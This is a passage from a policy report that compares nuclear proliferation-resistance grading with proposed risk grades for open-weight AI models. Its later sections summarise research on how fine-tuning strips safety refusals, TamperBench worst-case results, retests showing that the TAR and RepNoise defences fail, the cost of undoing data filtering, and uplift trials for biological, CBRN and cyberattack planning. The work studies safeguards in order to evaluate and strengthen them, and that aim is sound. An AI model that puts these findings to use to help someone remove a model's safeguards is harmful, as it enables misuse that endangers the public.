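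On that count, most of the inputs were objective. But the team had to assume several values because the IAEA keeps its inspection data confidential and companies protect their own. It largely assumed the details of inspection, which it concluded had the most direct effect on risk in this scenario. Counting inputs therefore understates how much the result depended on the team's assumptions.

The results for the misuse scenario are less clear. The study's text gives objective quantities as about 9% of the inputs, but the only shares in its chart are 14%, 33% and 53%. In both, over half of the inputs were objective facts stated in words.

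The team looked for overlap by mapping each input to the attributes it affected. In the diversion stage, only one input contributed to two attributes, and the team judged it harmless because it affected each differently. Other stages had more overlaps. The team also expected some properties of a material to make one stage easier for a state and another harder, so their effect on the total would depend on the weights. Two scenarios are too few to show how badly such problems distort a typical score, and the team called for more testing.

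The team concluded that assessors learn more from carrying out an assessment than from its final number. *Testing and Assessment of Inputs for Proliferation Risk Assessment Tools*, a shorter paper on the same project by Saltiel, Cleary and colleagues, says that technical results are, and probably should be, "nearly inconsequential" to international policy decisions compared with political factors. The fuller report says only that technical results may be less relevant.

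### Two assessments and what came of them

Both examples that the National Research Council's committee received used the Generation IV method, and neither makes a good case for letting a grade determine the decision.

The first came from the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which the Bush administration launched in 2006 to promote new reactors and the recycling of spent fuel. Analysts compared a fuel cycle that uses fuel once with cycles that recycle some or all of the heavy elements in spent fuel, including plutonium. They described the strengths and weaknesses of each but declined to name a preferred option, because the risks and benefits were complementary. Meanwhile, in a draft environmental statement for the same programme, the Department of Energy named a closed fuel cycle, which recycles spent fuel, as its preferred option.

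The department's preference therefore did not come from the proliferation assessment. A method that leaves its measures unweighted can easily end without a winner, so this doesn't mean the assessment failed. Weighting the measures would have produced a winner, but it might also have settled the choice without any official having to defend it.

The other assessment, published in 2008, had more influence. South Korea wanted US consent to use pyroprocessing, a technique for recycling spent fuel, on fuel that had come from the United States. The US government had at first decided that pyroprocessing did not count as reprocessing and was acceptable. The assessment compared it with PUREX, the conventional reprocessing method, and found a negligible difference in proliferation resistance between the two relative to using fuel only once. The US government relied partly on this finding when it changed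 its policy.

South Korea was still contesting the change in 2013. By then the two countries had begun a ten-year joint study that would examine, among other things, the proliferation resistance of pyroprocessing. The committee concluded that analysts should reassess a technology throughout its development, because closer examination had overturned the early judgement on pyroprocessing.

The disagreement has since become part of a wider one about South Korea's rights to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. According to Kim (2026, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*), Seoul sought advance US consent to enrich uranium or reprocess US spent fuel when the two countries negotiated their 2015 nuclear cooperation agreement, but did not get it. Presidents Lee Jae Myung and Donald Trump returned to the subject at a summit in October 2025, and formal talks on implementing the summit's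 agreements began in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). By mid-July the negotiators were struggling with the plan to widen South Korea's rights, and progress was much slower than expected, according to 유 (2026, *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건*).

Later that month the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could allow enrichment on Saudi territory, depending on a two-year joint study. The next day Trump added the condition that Saudi Arabia normalise relations with Israel. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) called the American position inconsistent. Both sides now argue mainly about trust and equal treatment. A grade for the technology would be the same in Seoul and Riyadh, so Washington could not use it to decide whether to treat them alike.

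### Why officials avoided scores

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nonproliferation programmes, told the committee that it did not usually use frameworks to guide its decisions, particularly those about a specific country. Officials did not want to rely on one combined measure. They feared that a framework would determine decisions instead of informing them, and might "box the decision maker in". They also worried that people would read "proliferation resistant" as "proliferation-proof".

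Another reason for officials was that they had learned little from the frameworks, which had not revealed any previously unknown proliferation problem. The committee therefore did not support a new or larger research programme to develop them. It also found the cost and time of a full assessment hard to justify for early research decisions.

The fear of misreading is well founded, since people repeat a label more often than its caveats. The fear of losing discretion is less persuasive. Officials naturally want to keep it, but the public may want a rule precisely because it limits what officials can do under pressure from an ally or an industry. The argument for discretion would be particularly weak coming from an AI company that was grading its own model.

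### Technical fixes for a political problem

A more fundamental criticism is that even a perfect score would measure the wrong thing. Acton's *The Myth of Proliferation-Resistant Technology* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2009) argues that proliferation is a political problem that technology alone can't solve. He criticizes enthusiasts for overselling the technical barriers and neglecting what governments would do with the technology, but he doesn't object to making diversion harder to carry out or easier to detect.

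South Korea and Canada were interested in a cycle that would reuse spent fuel from ordinary reactors in heavy-water reactors. The cycle had advantages if operators followed the plan. But if it sold well, more countries would own heavy-water reactors, which specialists generally consider a greater proliferation concern than ordinary ones. Nothing would oblige the owners to keep using the recycled fuel. An analyst who assessed only the intended fuel cycle would therefore miss that a product could score well on resistance and still make proliferation easier.

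The history of weapons programmes supports the emphasis on choice. Christopher Way, a political scientist at Cornell, told the 2011 workshop that six of the seven states that attempted to build weapons before 1970 favoured plutonium. After 1970, seven of nine favoured enriched uranium. By then, suppliers had tightened controls on reprocessing technology, and centrifuges had become easier to obtain and hide. An assessor who graded only reprocessing plants would have seen barriers rising while determined states were turning to enrichment.

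However, barriers may help. In Way's figures, six of the earlier attempts succeeded, compared with only three of the later ones, though there are far too few cases to separate the effect of controls from everything else that changed.

Acton also distrusted some of the graders. AREVA, which sold reprocessing services, helped to develop SAPRA. A SAPRA study found that the stages before and after the reactor were about as resistant to proliferation with reprocessing as without it, whereas the Generation IV method led to the opposite conclusion. Acton wanted states to agree on a common and transparent method, involve political scientists in it, and stop using assessments to defend choices they had already made. He also wanted politicians, rather than technical working groups, to decide how much weight to give proliferation relative to cost or safety.

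### Improving designs without ranking them

Some developers of these methods no longer try to rank fuel cycles. In August 2025, Scherer and colleagues wrote that for INPRO, the IAEA's assessment project, improving resistance is "not about assigning scores or rankings". INPRO aims to find vulnerabilities in a design and make it robust enough to withstand misuse over a lifetime that could approach a century. A failed criterion identifies a gap to close or a subject for research.

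INPRO assessors still rate the attractiveness of a state's materials and technologies on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". They use a high rating as a reason to add protective features, not as a judgment of the whole system.

The US project on advanced reactors and their fuel cycles, part of a programme called PRO-X, has taken a similar approach. *Proliferation Resistance Assessment Methodology* (Chirayath, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2025), the project's slides for an IAEA meeting in the same month, states that the method is for optimising each design and not for comparing types of reactor. The draft list has twelve attributes, mostly quantities that engineers can calculate, such as how much fissile material a reactor would produce in a year relative to its power. The team planned to test the method on four advanced reactors and one large conventional reactor.

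This method avoids several of the faults that the 2013 committee found. The attributes depend less on opinion, and a designer who compares two versions of the same reactor can hold most of the unknowns constant. But a government can't use the method to decide which type of reactor to buy. Since then, the project has given advice only to designers. A 2026 American Nuclear Society conference programme lists a paper by two project members on generic design recommendations for improving resistance.

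### What the frameworks do well

Although it listed faults, the committee judged the usual measures, such as cost and time, to be reasonable and the basic approach to be sound. It reasoned that working through a fuel cycle step by step helps analysts to organise what they know and explore possibilities they might have missed.

Analysts can also use the frameworks to compare the intrinsic features of present and future fuel cycles consistently, and to find where inspections would do the most good. The frameworks give specialists from different countries a common vocabulary, and give new specialists a structure for learning the subject. Robert Bari of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who spoke for the Generation IV method at the 2011 workshop, thought even a purely qualitative analysis could show decision-makers which threats go with which processes. But he did not think analysts could easily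 reduce the result to one value.

The committee pointed out that none of the methods has to produce a single number. Much of the case against a single grade therefore does not apply to the frameworks if their users present the parts separately.

The committee also found that the methods' results were consistent with each other and with accepted opinion. For example, enrichment and reprocessing had the lowest barriers under every method. This consistency is reassuring but doesn't prove the results accurate, because most of the methods grew out of the same list of attributes and relied on similar kinds of experts. The finding also seems to conflict with Acton's account of SAPRA and the Generation IV method. One explanation is that analysts using different methods can agree about which steps are weak but disagree about how much a weak step should lower the result for the whole cycle. If so,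 their results diverge when they have to produce an overall grade.

There is less evidence for case-by-case assessment than its popularity implies. The committee tested only the six frameworks against its detailed criteria, not case-by-case assessments. It described the specialists' work as systematic, but did not report whether they documented their elicitation or analysed uncertainty any better. Work that draws on secret intelligence is also hard for outsiders to check. The committee acknowledged that case-by-case teams also lack data about future plants and their owners. It reasonably treated frequent use as an indirect sign of usefulness, but officials might also favour case-by-case assessment because it leaves them more room to decide.

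Other parts of the US government do use structured scoring. The State Department has a tool for deciding which countries to work with first on nuclear, chemical and biological security, and the Department of Homeland Security has one for planning networks of nuclear detectors. In both cases, officials took part in the analysis and did not feel bound by the result.

The committee recommended something between a score and a free-form study. It advised the two Energy Department offices to agree on a short set of high-level questions about whether a proposed fuel cycle is much better or worse than today's once-through cycle, and to revisit those questions at each stage of development. US officials already work this way elsewhere. Assessments for nuclear cooperation agreements have to address nine requirements, and reviewers of nuclear exports answer seven questions each time. Because the questions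 stay the same, officials can compare answers across cases without having to combine them into a single score.

### Which faults a grade for AI models would share

Undocumented judgement would affect any grade for open-weight models. Evaluators can measure how many questions a model answers correctly, but somebody has to decide what score indicates a serious danger. A published tier would need a record of who made these judgements, how they reached them and where they disagreed.

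Nuclear grading's lack of uncertainty analysis would carry over to AI models as well. Developers often publish a margin of error for a test, but it doesn't cover the much larger doubt about whether a model that passes would help a real attacker. A sensitivity analysis could at least show whether changing one threshold or one expert's opinion would move the model to another tier.

Any weighted total would count a model's general capability more than once, since that capability also affects its autonomy and its skill in dangerous fields. Toh and Jain's tier scheme largely avoids this by taking the highest tier on any axis, but one mistaken rating can then determine the result.

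AI evaluators have a clear advantage over nuclear analysts, who often have to grade a plant that exists only on paper. A model is finished by the time its developer considers releasing it, so evaluators can run it, modify it and repeat the test. But they can't know what tools people will later connect to it, and those tools improve quickly, so its grade would also go out of date, probably much sooner than a nuclear one. A grade for an AI model should therefore include a date and specify the version and tools that the evaluators tested.

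Labels on AI models would be as easy to misread as those in the nuclear field. A "green" label would mean that somebody judged the model's risks acceptable under stated assumptions, but a busy customer could take it to mean that the model is safe.

The problem of unknown owners is worse for AI, and it also weakens the case for tailored assessment. Specialists can advise on whether to sell a reactor to a particular country because they can study its government, industry and neighbours. A developer that publishes weights supplies everyone at once, so specialists would have to consider all users rather than tailor their advice to one. Developers also release open-weight models so often that few governments could assemble a new panel of experts for each. A fixed list of questions, like the one for nuclear exports, would be easier to apply at that pace.

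## Whether model safeguards survive fine-tuning

If a little fine-tuning could strip the safeguards from any model, every model would get the lowest grade for misuse resistance. Tiers are therefore useful only if models differ measurably in tamper resistance, which is how well their safeguards survive changes to the weights. Supporters of worst-case evaluations assume that tamper resistance is close to zero in every model.

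The published tests largely support that assumption for models trained to refuse. The results are more encouraging for models that never learned the dangerous material, although even this barrier has so far been fairly easy to overcome.

### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Later, much shorter stages teach it how to behave, which includes refusing dangerous requests. A model that refuses a question about a pathogen may therefore still have the answer in its weights.

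A little fine-tuning can bring out an answer that a safeguarded model withholds, because it only has to change the model's behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely alters them. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a few dozen training examples could undo existing defences of this kind within minutes.

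A developer can instead filter documents about a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data. Fine-tuning then has to teach the model the subject, which takes more computing power and, above all, a good collection of the missing material. Tse and colleagues point out that a user can't reactivate a capability the model never acquired.

"Unlearning" methods aim for the same result at a later stage, by training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. An ordinary test can fail to distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, but fine-tuning can reveal the difference. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests a good check, which is to fine-tune the model on an unrelated subject. If the knowledge has really gone, this should not restore it. In both of the defences the paper examined, much of the lost ability came back.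 O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar check on models trained with filtered data, and the models' scores on the dangerous subject did not improve. A defence the team had added after training quickly failed the same check.

### A benchmark on which every model does badly

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a published scale of tamper resistance. Researchers had proposed dozens of defences, but each team chose its own attacks and measures, so the results were very hard to compare.

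TamperBench tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. Each model went through nine kinds of modification. Some imitated a customer who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for an innocent purpose, while others imitated an attacker. For each combination of model and modification, TamperBench tried many variants and kept the most harmful result.

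An automated grader then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. A higher score means the safeguards held up less well.

A result counted only if the modified model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. This limit matters because heavy modification can leave a model too damaged to help anyone cause harm, even if it agrees to every request. When the team dropped the limit, one model's accuracy on the test fell from 59% to 18%.

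Hossain and colleagues give two summary figures for each model. The worst-case score is the highest that any modification achieved within the limit, and it exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models, including those with added defences. The average score covers only the malicious modifications and roughly indicates how long an attacker might have to search for one that works.

A model can do better on average than in the worst case. Qwen3-4B had an average of 0.76 and a worst case of 0.85, compared with 0.84 and 0.89 for the same model before its later training stages. Those stages seem to have blocked some of the easier attacks but not the most effective one. The Llama 3 models did not show even this modest benefit. Their versions with later training were typically slightly more harmful after tampering, apparently because they gave better answers.

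The worst case matters more than the average in deciding whether to release a model's weights. An attacker needs only one modification that works, and others can then download the resulting model. A good average might delay the first attacker but offers little protection after that.

Neither figure measures danger directly, since a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. A high final score can also partly reflect weak original safeguards, as with one Mistral model that scored 0.64 before any modification. Most of the models were far smaller than the leading ones, but size alone does not appear to protect a model. The team's early tests of models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters produced scores between 0.86 and 0.93, similar to or higher than those of smaller models in the same families.

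A regulator could not use these worst-case scores to sort releases, because all are high and most are close together. Researchers can still learn from them because the benchmark registers partial progress. When the team used a much weaker attack, one defence cut the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but cut a Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, no version of the defences in this comparison kept the score below 0.82. Someone trying to improve the defence could tell from these results that it has some effect, that the effect depends on the model, and roughly how strong an attack overcomes it.

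Another defence made innocent modifications less damaging, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but did not change the average for malicious ones. It could help a hospital avoid accidentally weakening a model's safeguards when fine-tuning it. TamperBench also shows that some defences mainly make a model worse. Two of the seven that the team rebuilt cut the Llama models' scores on the general test from about 0.4 to less than 0.1, yet the average harmfulness after tampering was still at least 0.70.

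Qi and colleagues compare evaluating model safeguards to certifying safes. One common rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or a longer attack. A resistance grade for a model could likewise specify which modifications the evaluators tried and how much training they used. Nuclear analysts similarly rate barriers against one type of misuser at a time. But a 15-minute delay is useful to a shopkeeper because the police may arrive, whereas nobody is likely to interrupt a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model.

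### Claims that did not survive a retest

TamperBench's results are much less encouraging than the claims developers of defences made two years earlier. The best-known of these defences is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presented it as the first method to give language models strong protection against a wide variety of tampering.

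TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. It then simulates attacks on the model during further training and adjusts the weights so that these attacks fail and an attacker would find it hard to reach good performance on the harmful task. A second objective preserves the model's harmless abilities.

Researchers usually measure the durability of such a defence in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps, based on tests against 28 attacks. In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to only hundreds of steps.

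Qi and colleagues used the developers' own code to repeat three of the original tests five times each, with different random numbers in every run. They scored the model on a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing would give 25%, and the defended model scored about that before any attack. The developers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to around 45%. In the retest, the highest score from each attack was above 60%, close to that of the original model without TAR. The developers' figures were within the range of the new results, so they had reported their tests accurately but had run them too few times to see how badly the defence could fail.

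The problem was harder to notice because TAR's headline result was a mean across all 28 attacks, and in biology 20 of these were variations on a single approach. This mean is a poor guide to what an attacker could do, since an attacker would keep trying variations and use the one that worked.

A second defence, RepNoise, did no better. Its developers found that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But when Qi and colleagues repeated those tests, the worst runs in several of them left the model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

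Qi and colleagues accept that both methods may make attacks harder in some cases, and TamperBench provides some evidence that TAR does. The TAR model's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama model's. However, even before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model, and only part of that difference came from answers in the wrong format. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore come from the model being less capable.

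The pattern goes beyond these two methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review of the field, finds that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but that even the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them. A step usually uses several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Hossain and colleagues restate both figures in steps, which hides this difference in units. For TAR, however, the original claim was in steps, and retests broke the defence well within the number claimed.

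Developers can overestimate tamper resistance in good faith. Tamirisa and colleagues published their models and code, which allowed other researchers to find the weaknesses. But on this record, a grader who accepted a developer's own figure would usually overestimate the model's resistance.

### Models that never learned the material

The main evidence for filtering training data comes from O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They trained one model on the full collection and the others after removing documents related to biological threats.

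The stricter filter rejected any document that contained at least two terms from a list, between 8% and 9% of the total. A milder version passed the suspicious documents in the last stage of training to a second program, which let the harmless ones through. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. Because the models differed mainly in their data, the team could attribute differences in behaviour to the filter.

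To measure those differences, O'Brien and colleagues used questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could answer many of these correctly without knowing any biology (choosing the longest answer worked 46% of the time), so the team removed the easiest to guess and added a format in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

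The team then fine-tuned the models on the kind of material the filter had removed. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times the resistance of models with the best defences added after training.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can manage 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill for thousands more, at very little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing, assuming the attacker already had suitable data and knew how to fine-tune a model.

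The data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that other researchers spent more than $200,000 producing the harmless stand-in material and accompanying questions, and expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble. But they say nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to the results of training on it.

A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding a later defence helped, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. They argue that the model would probably add little, because a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model. That argument is persuasive for a single fact but less so for a long project in which a model has to find, understand and combine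 many documents. *Open Technical Problems* reports no known direct test of how far a lack of knowledge would hinder a large model in such work.

Filtering training data seems to work better against some dangers than others. It can remove precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but it has not reliably stopped models from producing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests, neither of which takes specialist knowledge. Hacking skills are also hard to filter out because attackers and defenders need many of the same ones. For example, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but this lowered the model's score on the company's exploit test only modestly. *Open Technical Problems* reports that the filtering OpenAI tried with gpt-oss was ineffective, and suggests that results may depend on how developers filter. Developers rarely publish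 how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why filtering failed.

### Whether the barrier grows with the model

GLM-5.3 has more than forty times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so the effect of size matters. Three studies from 2026 used models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters, but each trained models of several sizes to look for a trend.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because small models are too weak for tests of dangerous abilities. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing words and phrases worked far better in their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to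 match the grasp of medical text of a model filtered this way, compared with about one thirtieth for a model trained with whole documents removed. Both methods had more effect in larger models.

The results for fine-tuning were more mixed. The largest model with the finer filter needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as a model that had gone through unlearning to regain an ordinary model's performance on medical text. The one trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents and found a more than tenfold advantage, but they studied a different subject, compared filtering with different defences and measured recovery differently. Their result therefore doesn't establish a tenfold advantage for filtering in general. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original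 training.

Their study suggests that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even if filtering kept it from learning that subject. After refusal training, models with the finer filter refused medical questions about twice as often as ordinary models, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Models trained without medical documents struggled to tell medical questions from others. A developer could therefore use filtering and refusals together, if the filter is precise enough.

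Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen the barrier. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data and then, at regular intervals during pretraining, used some of those documents to push the model towards worse predictions of medical text. The table gives the amount of medical text, in millions of tokens, that each model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model did:

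| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

As the models grew, filtering alone became slightly easier to undo. With suppression, the fine-tuning needed to undo the safeguard rose more than fivefold, and in the largest model it was 20 times as much as with filtering alone. Unlearning after pretraining added little at any size. The suppressed models lost some ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, but much less than they lost in medicine.

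This is the most promising trend in the recent work, and it suggests that developers should build the barrier during pretraining instead of adding it afterwards. The barrier is still weak in absolute terms, because 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the text used to pretrain the model.

Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on protein language models, which could pose a risk themselves. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some with viral proteins in the training data and some without. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left their other abilities mostly intact, and the effect grew with model size.

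Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was less than $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is "not durable" against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data, though they think the cost could become a serious obstacle in much larger models. They trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so the trend is uncertain. They also left out the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most sequences are public.

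A filtered model is more like low enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, than like plutonium in a guarded store. But enrichment requires an industrial plant, while the published estimates for restoring filtered knowledge are below $100, plus the cost of the data. A grade could credit a developer for filtering if independent testers had tried to undo it and had reported how much training and what kind of data they used. The credit would have to depend on the type of danger, because filtering out public protein sequences is much easier to reverse than filtering out knowledge few people have written down.

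## Whether time, skill and cost of misuse can be estimated

Researchers need only the model and some computers to measure how many training steps its safeguards withstand. The time, skill and money somebody would need to cause harm once the safeguards fail are much harder to estimate, because they depend on who is trying. Nuclear engineers deal with this by choosing a country and making assumptions about it.

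### Grading a system against an actor

The Generation IV International Forum describes its measure of technical difficulty as a subjective probability, which here means experts' estimate of how likely a state is to fail. The experts have to assume what the state can do at the time of the assessment, given its skills, workforce, money, uranium supplies, industry and nuclear experience.

The cost rating also depends on the state. With the manual's example military budgets, the same project, costing $600 million a year, would rate "medium" for a state that has $2 billion (30%) and "very low" for one that has $20 billion (3%). A grade therefore means little unless it is given for a particular actor as well as a particular system.

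Acquiring a system can also change what the actor is able to do. A state's first reprocessing plant may give it new pathways to a weapon, so the forum wants analysts to specify whether they are assuming the state's abilities before or after it acquires the plant. This problem is harder to avoid with AI, because one of the main things people want from a model is expert guidance, which the manual notes can make a technical task easier for a state. An evaluator has to estimate what a person could do with the model's help, and that is difficult to work out by testing the two separately.

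Nuclear analysts have few states to consider, and public sources describe those states' industries and budgets. Christopher Way's figures on weapons programmes cover only sixteen attempts. A site that hosts open-weight models can count downloads, but the count doesn't show who the downloaders are, what they can do, or how many copies they pass on.

The number of possible misusers also affects how reassuring a probability is. A 98% chance of failure is reassuring if only one state might try. If a thousand people tried independently with the same odds, about twenty would succeed.

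### Describing who might misuse a model

James Zhang has proposed a taxonomy that would make developers' assumptions about misusers explicit before they release a model's weights. It has no fixed types such as "terrorist" or "hacker". A developer builds a profile by choosing a tier for each of six traits:

| Trait | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | types prompts into existing apps | makes breakthroughs in the field |
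| Prior knowledge of the dangerous subject | none | intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | one person or a few | institution with over a hundred members |
| Infrastructure | publicly available resources | large, permanent facilities |
| Money | under $1,000 | over $10 million |
| Time, including preparation | under 24 hours | over six months |

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other traits have five each, so the scheme allows 12,500 profiles. Zhang works through two. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology, working alone for several months with less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals with more money and better AI skills, who know little about their target and want to finish within a week.

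Under a vague policy, the researcher and the criminals might both count as "moderately capable", but the researcher already knows the science and would mainly need help with planning, while the criminals would need the model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Zhang suggests testing the researcher's case with expert participants and the criminals' case with teams that work together over several sessions.

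Assessors could still disagree about the tiers. Zhang puts the researcher in the second tier for technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own copy of a model. But Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer apps, which fits the first tier better. Two companies using the scheme would probably disagree in similar ways.

Most developers are much vaguer than this. Zhang surveyed the twelve developers that had published frontier safety policies by April 2026. Magic, an AI coding company, was the most specific about cyberattacks, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others used phrases such as "well-resourced", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published such descriptions.

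Zhang asks developers to use their safety policies to describe the actors they are worried about, covering all six traits, before they design any tests. Each model's documentation should then explain how the tests matched those profiles. An outside body could check both and keep a public register of the results, leaving out dangerous details. Medical researchers register their analysis plans in advance for a similar reason, to avoid choosing a convenient method after seeing the results.

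The taxonomy would make two developers' tests easier to compare, but it does not estimate how many people fit each profile or how likely they are to succeed.

### What happened when novices tried

The best evidence about success comes from randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to work with or without AI. Researchers call the improvement that AI brings "uplift".

The largest such trial in a biology laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for steps in making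 a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, which makes the trial more relevant to open-weight models.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. The team had expected many more successes, and with so few, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

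The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further before stopping. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

Some people took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to learn from a chatbot. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that the models' advice had often been wrong. In one core task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI reached the hands-on stage with an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Nobody knows whether the others would have done as well with better advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the worst mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues think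 future trials could find greater uplift.

AI has already helped people a lot with biology done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). A grade based on that result alone would probably have overstated how much the model helped in the laboratory.

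In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used an unreleased AI model, another used only public tools, and a third planned without the model and then revised its plans with it. The study was unusually specific about the attacker. Most participants had some relevant education but no completed degree in the subject, and in most scenarios they played a lone attacker with $7,500.

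Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores for likely success are expert predictions.

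In cybersecurity, the research organisation RAND ran a trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 participants, half of them using AI, attempted three simulated attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of the estimates of AI's effect were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

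### Whether a trial could support a grade

A state following a nuclear pathway has to pay for every step, so the costs add up. But most people who misuse an open-weight model could use a copy whose safeguards someone else had already removed. Adding the cost of removal to the cost of every attack would therefore overstate the model's resistance.

The trials also differed in their model safeguards. Active Site's participants used models without their usual filters. In the cybersecurity trial, half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. That trial may therefore understate what the same people could have done with an altered open-weight model of equal ability.

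Gupta and colleagues report that, after their study, developers added training and filters that brought the model back below the thresholds. If the model were open-weight, users could switch off the filters and try to undo the training, so the result from before these changes would be the safer guide.

Trial results, like nuclear assessments, go out of date quickly. A member of the Active Site trial's team notes that developers launched four new frontier models while it was running (METR, 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year of dedicated work.

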